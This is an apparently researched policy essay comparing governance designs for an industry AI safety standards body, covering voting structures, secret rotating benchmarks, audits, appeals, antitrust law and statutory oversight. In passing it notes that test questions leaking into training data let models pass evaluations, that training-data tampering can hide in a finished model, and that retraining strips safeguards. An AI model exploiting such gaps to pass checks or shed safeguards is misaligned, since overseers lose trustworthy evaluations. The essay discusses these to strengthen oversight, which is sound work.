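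### Balanced voting

An AI body could copy FSC's equal chambers or FINRA's mix of public and industry seats. Both are meant to stop industry from dominating, but an industry bloc that opposes a new rule can block it under FSC's system and can be outvoted under FINRA's.

A proposal might require a 30-day test before any member releases a frontier model, with every industry member opposed and everyone else in favor.

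| Who votes | Votes in favour | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founders' board of three companies | 0 of 3 | 2 votes | Fails |
| A board of 12 public and 10 industry members | 12 of 22 (55%) | 12 votes | Passes |
| Three equal chambers for industry, public-interest groups and researchers | 67% overall, but 0% of industry | A majority in every chamber | Fails |

Industry has 45 percent of the votes on the mixed board and only 33 percent in the chambers, yet it can block the rule only in the chambers, because every chamber must agree. The public members have a small majority on the mixed board, so if one of them sides with industry, the vote is tied at 11 each and the rule fails. Requiring a two-thirds majority, which means 15 votes, would also let industry block the rule on the mixed board.

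The chambers look better if the 30-day test already exists and industry wants to cut it to ten days. The founders' board would agree at once. On the mixed board, industry would need two public members to switch sides. With chambers, it would need a majority in each of the other two chambers. Equal chambers therefore suit a body that starts with strict rules, but are a poor choice for one that hopes to tighten weak rules later. If the founders want chambers, they should put the test in the charter before the industry chamber gets its veto.

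Mueller and Yoo (2025) suggest in *Taking Standards Seriously* that AI standards bodies could require consensus within each group of stakeholders. They point out that without this rule, if campaigners make up 15 percent of the participants, a body could declare consensus even though most of the campaigners object. The rule would protect the campaigners, but it would also let industry block proposals. A deadline could limit the damage. For example, a proposal could go to a board with a public majority if the groups haven't agreed within 90 days.

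The small number of AI firms makes the industry seats harder to design. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that an AI equivalent might have a dozen. That article, published in April, gave every member firm a seat. By July, Thomas preferred that members elect a limited number of industry governors, which makes it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals.

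Thomas also wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. But a majority of the industry governors would have to support each new independent governor, so that industry respects whoever is chosen. With ten industry governors, five could block any candidate, which would give industry a veto over who casts the deciding votes even though it would lose its veto over rules.

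Industry won't always vote as a bloc. Mueller and Yoo note that chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and app makers have competing priorities. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models might well support a 30-day test, so a chamber that counted them as industry would be less likely to block it.

### A monitor made up of public authorities

An AI version of the accounting trustees' Monitoring Board would approve appointments but not interfere with the tests. Its members could include CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect American allies to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations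 from the start. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and would be familiar with the need for secrecy.

An official in Tokyo can judge whether a candidate is independent of Google without learning how a model might help someone make a pathogen, so secrecy is a smaller obstacle here than it looks. It is less clear why governments would join. Many countries already relied on the accounting standards when the Monitoring Board began, so their regulators had a stake in how those standards were set. The AI authority has no rules yet for governments to adopt, and joining its monitoring board could look like endorsing them in advance.

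A monitor that depended on one government would also be subject to that government's politics. For that reason, Thomas would let a federal supervisor veto candidates for the board but not remove sitting members. Dividing the power among several countries would offer similar protection. The founders can offer governments these seats now, but governments may refuse them.

### Open drafting and secret tests

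If staff can update the tests without a full consultation, the public still needs a way to object. Thomas would treat benchmark updates like FINRA's minor rule changes, which take effect immediately, though the supervising agency can suspend them later.

Someone would still have to decide which changes count as minor. The authority could raise the threshold for frontier models and call it a technical update, even if the change exempted several companies. One safeguard would be to require full consultation for any change that lets more models pass testing or avoid it.

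Publishing the tests themselves may make them easier to pass. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, warn that test questions can end up in a model's training data, and that even similar questions may let it "study for the test". A body with 1,000 questions could replace 250 of them every three months and publish the old ones. No question would stay in use for more than a year, and outsiders could check the quality of past tests. Questions about biological weapons would have to stay secret even after they were replaced, so only scientists with security clearance could check those.

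Nguyen and colleagues propose disclosing results at three levels. The public would see ratings, the developer would see confidential findings, and people with clearance would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels settled before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. A rating is still hard to contest without reasons, so the authority should explain in general terms why a model passed.

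Consultation on the general rules also has to give people enough time to respond, because short comment periods favour companies with full-time standards staff, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge.

### Auditors and immature measurement

The companies already plan to have the authority set auditors' qualifications. To avoid the conflict of interest at FSC, the authority would also need to collect the audit fees and assign the auditors. The conflict matters more when auditors have so few clients. An audit firm whose clients are three developers of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left, while a forest certifier would lose very little if one sawmill left. The founders could agree to pool the fees now, although under the White House accord each is due to hire its own auditor by 31 December.

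It is less clear what an auditor can honestly certify. Nguyen and colleagues say frontier testing has no settled science. Models soon reach the maximum score on a benchmark, published scores often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate may no longer apply if the company changes the model the next day. They propose certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and stating openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

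Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole process, because some faults, such as tampering with the training data, may be invisible in the finished model. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors look at how a company works as well as what it makes. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the risk is that a company keeps excellent records and still releases a dangerous model. A safety body would therefore need to combine process audits with whatever capability tests are reliable enough to use.

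Setting tests too early also has drawbacks. Mueller and Yoo recall that ISO planned an elaborate set of computer network standards before engineers had tried them at scale. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a looser group, approved designs that already worked, and its standards prevailed. This is a good reason to treat early AI tests as provisional, but a weaker reason to delay them, because lacking a safety test can do more harm than lacking a network standard.

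Some improvements don't depend on better science. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report a failure even if the company fixes it before release. Otherwise a developer could block the few prompts that caused the failure, and the public would see only that the model later passed. They also want auditors' confidentiality agreements published, so that readers know what an auditor isn't allowed to tell them.

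Finding independent testers will be difficult too. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and many of the people with relevant experience work at the AI companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from industry. A strict cap might leave too few people to run the tests, so requiring staff to sell their shares is an easier place to start.

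### Outside review of decisions

An AI safety body could send disputes to an independent panel, as ICANN does. A developer whose model fails the body's assessment would have a strong incentive to use it. ICANN's claimants must prove direct harm, but people who think a dangerous model has passed too easily would need a right to complain without that proof. The charter could give that right to a list of scientific and public-interest organisations.

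Employees may be the first to know that something is wrong. Thomas proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the regulator's board. The officers could also hold a professional licence that remains valid if they change employers. An officer with other job prospects should find it easier to object, though one who owns many of the employer's shares might still hesitate.

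A panel could still review secret evidence if its members included people with security clearance. Speed is a greater difficulty, since ICANN's .web case took more than two years and a model may be out of date in six months. The panel would need to decide within weeks and have a rule for whether the model can be released in the meantime. If a developer appeals after its model fails, the model should probably stay unreleased. A mistaken failure costs some weeks of sales, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But if every challenge to a pass automatically delayed release, any rival could hold up a model, so the panel could first take a few days to decide whether the complaint has substance.

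Such a panel could usually tell whether the authority had followed its own rules, but it would be less able to settle experts' disagreements about what a test result means.

### Contracts that guarantee access

Today companies decide for each release whether to let outsiders test a model, and testers usually sign non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and model access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include unreleased models that the company uses internally.

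Suppose a founding company promises $30 million a year for five years and leaves after the second year because its model failed. It would still owe $90 million, which would protect the authority's budget. But a delay to a major model could cost the company more than the $90 million, so the debt alone might not stop it from leaving. The contract would also need to let an arbitrator order the company to provide access.

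The contract needs a party that wants to enforce it. Clark and Hadfield (2019), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, cite the Bangladesh Accord as an example of private rules with third-party enforcement. The Accord worked partly because the companies signed it with unions, which represented people who could die in an unsafe factory. AI has no obvious equivalent. A public-interest group or a large customer could sign, but it would need money for lawyers and a reason to risk its relationship with the developers. If only the companies sign, each may overlook the others' breaches in the hope that they will overlook its own.

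Companies also need a reason to sign. The FSC can offer a label that retailers want, but few people choose a chatbot by its safety certificate. Governments could provide some of the missing demand, and Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that meet approved standards. Mueller and Yoo note that complying with a recognised standard can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. They add that the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that falsely claims to comply. Public promises are therefore already partly enforceable, though a company can reduce its risk by promising less.

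### Antitrust law as a check

Rival companies that agree on when to release products, or on which products are acceptable, may break American antitrust law. The law is an obstacle for a safety body's founders, but it also protects other people from them, as two Supreme Court cases show.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, but a small competitor, Hydrolevel, had started to win customers. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the committee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman then wrote the reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's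 device. The Court held the society liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on a private electrical code. Indian Head made plastic pipes for electrical wiring and wanted a fire-safety association to allow them in its code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. The association decided that they had followed the letter of its rules but not their purpose. Allied, one of the steel pipe makers, argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because companies with a financial interest had themselves taken part in setting a private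 standard that affected the market.

A start-up could use similar arguments if an employee of a founding member sat on a testing committee and deliberately misinterpreted a rule to the detriment of its model, or if the founding members packed a vote. It could claim three times its losses. The threat of such a suit is especially valuable for a body that no government supervises. But it protects competitors much better than the public, since a weak safety test that treats every company equally may not harm competition. A remedy can also come too late, as it did for Hydrolevel, which had gone out of business long before the Court ruled.

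The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits a registered standards body's antitrust liability to actual damages, provided that its process is open and balanced and includes appeals. The companies that take part don't get this protection. A body run by a board of three founders would struggle to qualify, which gives the founders a practical reason to share power.

Ball warns that companies risk an antitrust case even when they share safety research directly, and recommends that they use an intermediary. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Such an exemption would do little to weaken antitrust protection, because telling a rival about a new hacking technique doesn't shut anyone out of the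 market.

An exemption for common release rules or a coordinated slowdown would be much riskier. It could stop excluded competitors from suing when the founders have the most power over them. Thomas wants a statute that allows this coordination, but he would require a federal agency to approve the rules. Without that approval, the exemption would remove one of the few outside checks on the authority without replacing it. Congress could limit the exemption to rules that an agency has approved after public comment, and keep the right to sue over deliberate attempts to exclude a rival.

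### Supervision by statute

A law could make membership compulsory, which would largely solve the problems of access, funding and the missing label. Thomas would also give the federal supervisor a way to respond when the private regulator fails to act, which is the main gap in the SEC's oversight of FINRA. The supervisor could ask the private regulator for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the proposed rule wasn't good enough or never came. It could also enforce the rules directly and penalise the regulator for neglecting them.

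Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No developer could then threaten to withhold a third of the budget.

The supervisor, not the members, would decide who has to join. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only a handful now reach, and later switch to a test of what models can do. The switch matters because a developer can reach the same capability with less computing power in training by using more when the model answers questions (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). A capability that would take 10²⁶ calculations to train in one design might take 10²⁴ in another, a hundredth of the threshold.

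Foreign models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to cover. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless the version they offer meets American rules. He suggests testing open-weight models at public expense and keeping a register of those that are cleared. A business that used a registered model would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. He accepts that this would work better for businesses than for individuals, and that a determined user could still get a foreign model.

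Ansari's review of earlier work suggests that rules enforced only through large cloud providers leave open-weight models uncovered. He also assessed 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state. Retraining can remove safeguards built into a model. A statute could therefore cover most commercial use in the United States, but not a hostile government or a skilled person with a downloaded model.

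Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules without a vote on them. Thomas defends this as normal, since foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they didn't write. But the lack of a vote still leaves the body with weak input legitimacy abroad and gives other countries a reason to insist on their own tests. In the long run, Thomas favours having each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' results.

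Congress may take years to pass any of this. As a stopgap, Thomas proposes using the Defense Production Act, which would let the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust law. CAISI would then approve the group's testing guidelines. This would restore some public supervision quickly, but only if the White House wanted it.

### Rival designs

Other proposals combine these mechanisms differently. The most ambitious, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), would require developers to hire one of several competing private regulators licensed by government. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would itself have to hire such a regulator.

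| Proposal | Who writes the detailed rules | Can developers stay out? | What government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Yoo | Open standards bodies | Yes | Holds companies to their promises and can threaten stricter rules |
| Ball | Competing licensed bodies | Yes, but without protection from some lawsuits | Licenses the bodies |
| Hadfield and Clark | Competing licensed regulators | No | Sets the outcomes and checks the regulators |
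| Manheim and colleagues | A permanent board for audit standards | Depends on the law | Takes part, and decides what to require |
| Thomas | One self-regulatory organisation | No | Approves rules, can write its own and hears appeals |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A body with no industry money | At first, under the Hassabis plan they build on | Provides intelligence on threats |

Mueller and Yoo argue that critics compare private standards with an ideal regulator that doesn't exist, while real agencies are slow, lack expertise and are also open to capture. This argument is fair, and they admit that companies may ignore a standard that costs money and brings no quick benefit. They expect the threat of regulation and public anger to keep companies from choosing weak standards. Forestry gives some reason to doubt this, because PEFC has more industry support than FSC and certifies more forest. The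 threat of regulation also looks weak while the White House prefers a voluntary accord.

Hadfield and Clark want competition to produce better ways to test AI. In their example, a government expert group would license testing firms that can give high confidence that a model won't help people make certain biological weapons. The firms would compete on cost and efficiency, and lose their licences if their work was poor. The quality of testing is easier to judge for self-driving cars, because a government can count accidents. With biological weapons there may be no incidents to count until it is too late, so the experts would have to examine the tests themselves. Thomas objects that the experts would then be duplicating the testing firms' work.

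The small number of developers is an even bigger problem for this design. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies can't sustain a competitive market of regulators. Even with six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by displeasing one. Hadfield and Clark hope that regulators will work in many countries, but the frontier developers in those countries would mostly be the same few companies. The design seems better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring or banking.

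Ball's proposal gives developers a stronger reason to join. A certified company would be protected from negligence and similar claims over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator did its job badly, the government could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose the protection. Ball expects this to keep companies away from lenient regulators. But if one regulator covered four of the six biggest developers, a government might hesitate to revoke its licence, because all four would lose protection at once. Thomas argues that a regulator with very few members would also be weak, because there would be little peer pressure to keep standards up.

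Ball's protection would also leave some victims with nobody worth suing. He mentions a version that covers only smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. That version would suit a body concerned with catastrophes much better, because developers would still face lawsuits over the worst harms.

Manheim and colleagues propose a more modest mechanism, a permanent board that could keep revising its audit guidance, as accounting boards do. Of these mechanisms, it is the one the founders could set up soonest. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and learned to handle images in less than a year, so a fixed audit standard would quickly have become inadequate. They accept that a board wouldn't solve the problem of capture by itself, and it would have no power to stop a release.

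Nguyen and colleagues address capture by separating the sources of funding. Only non-industry funds would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and research and civil rights organisations would carry out the evaluations. Writing specifications should cost far less than running tests on frontier models, so charitable foundations could plausibly pay for it. The accounting board's long struggle to get governments to contribute suggests that public money would be harder to find. Dividing the work among several organisations makes it easier for each to blame the others if a dangerous model is approved, so their agreement would have to name the one that decides whether a model passes.
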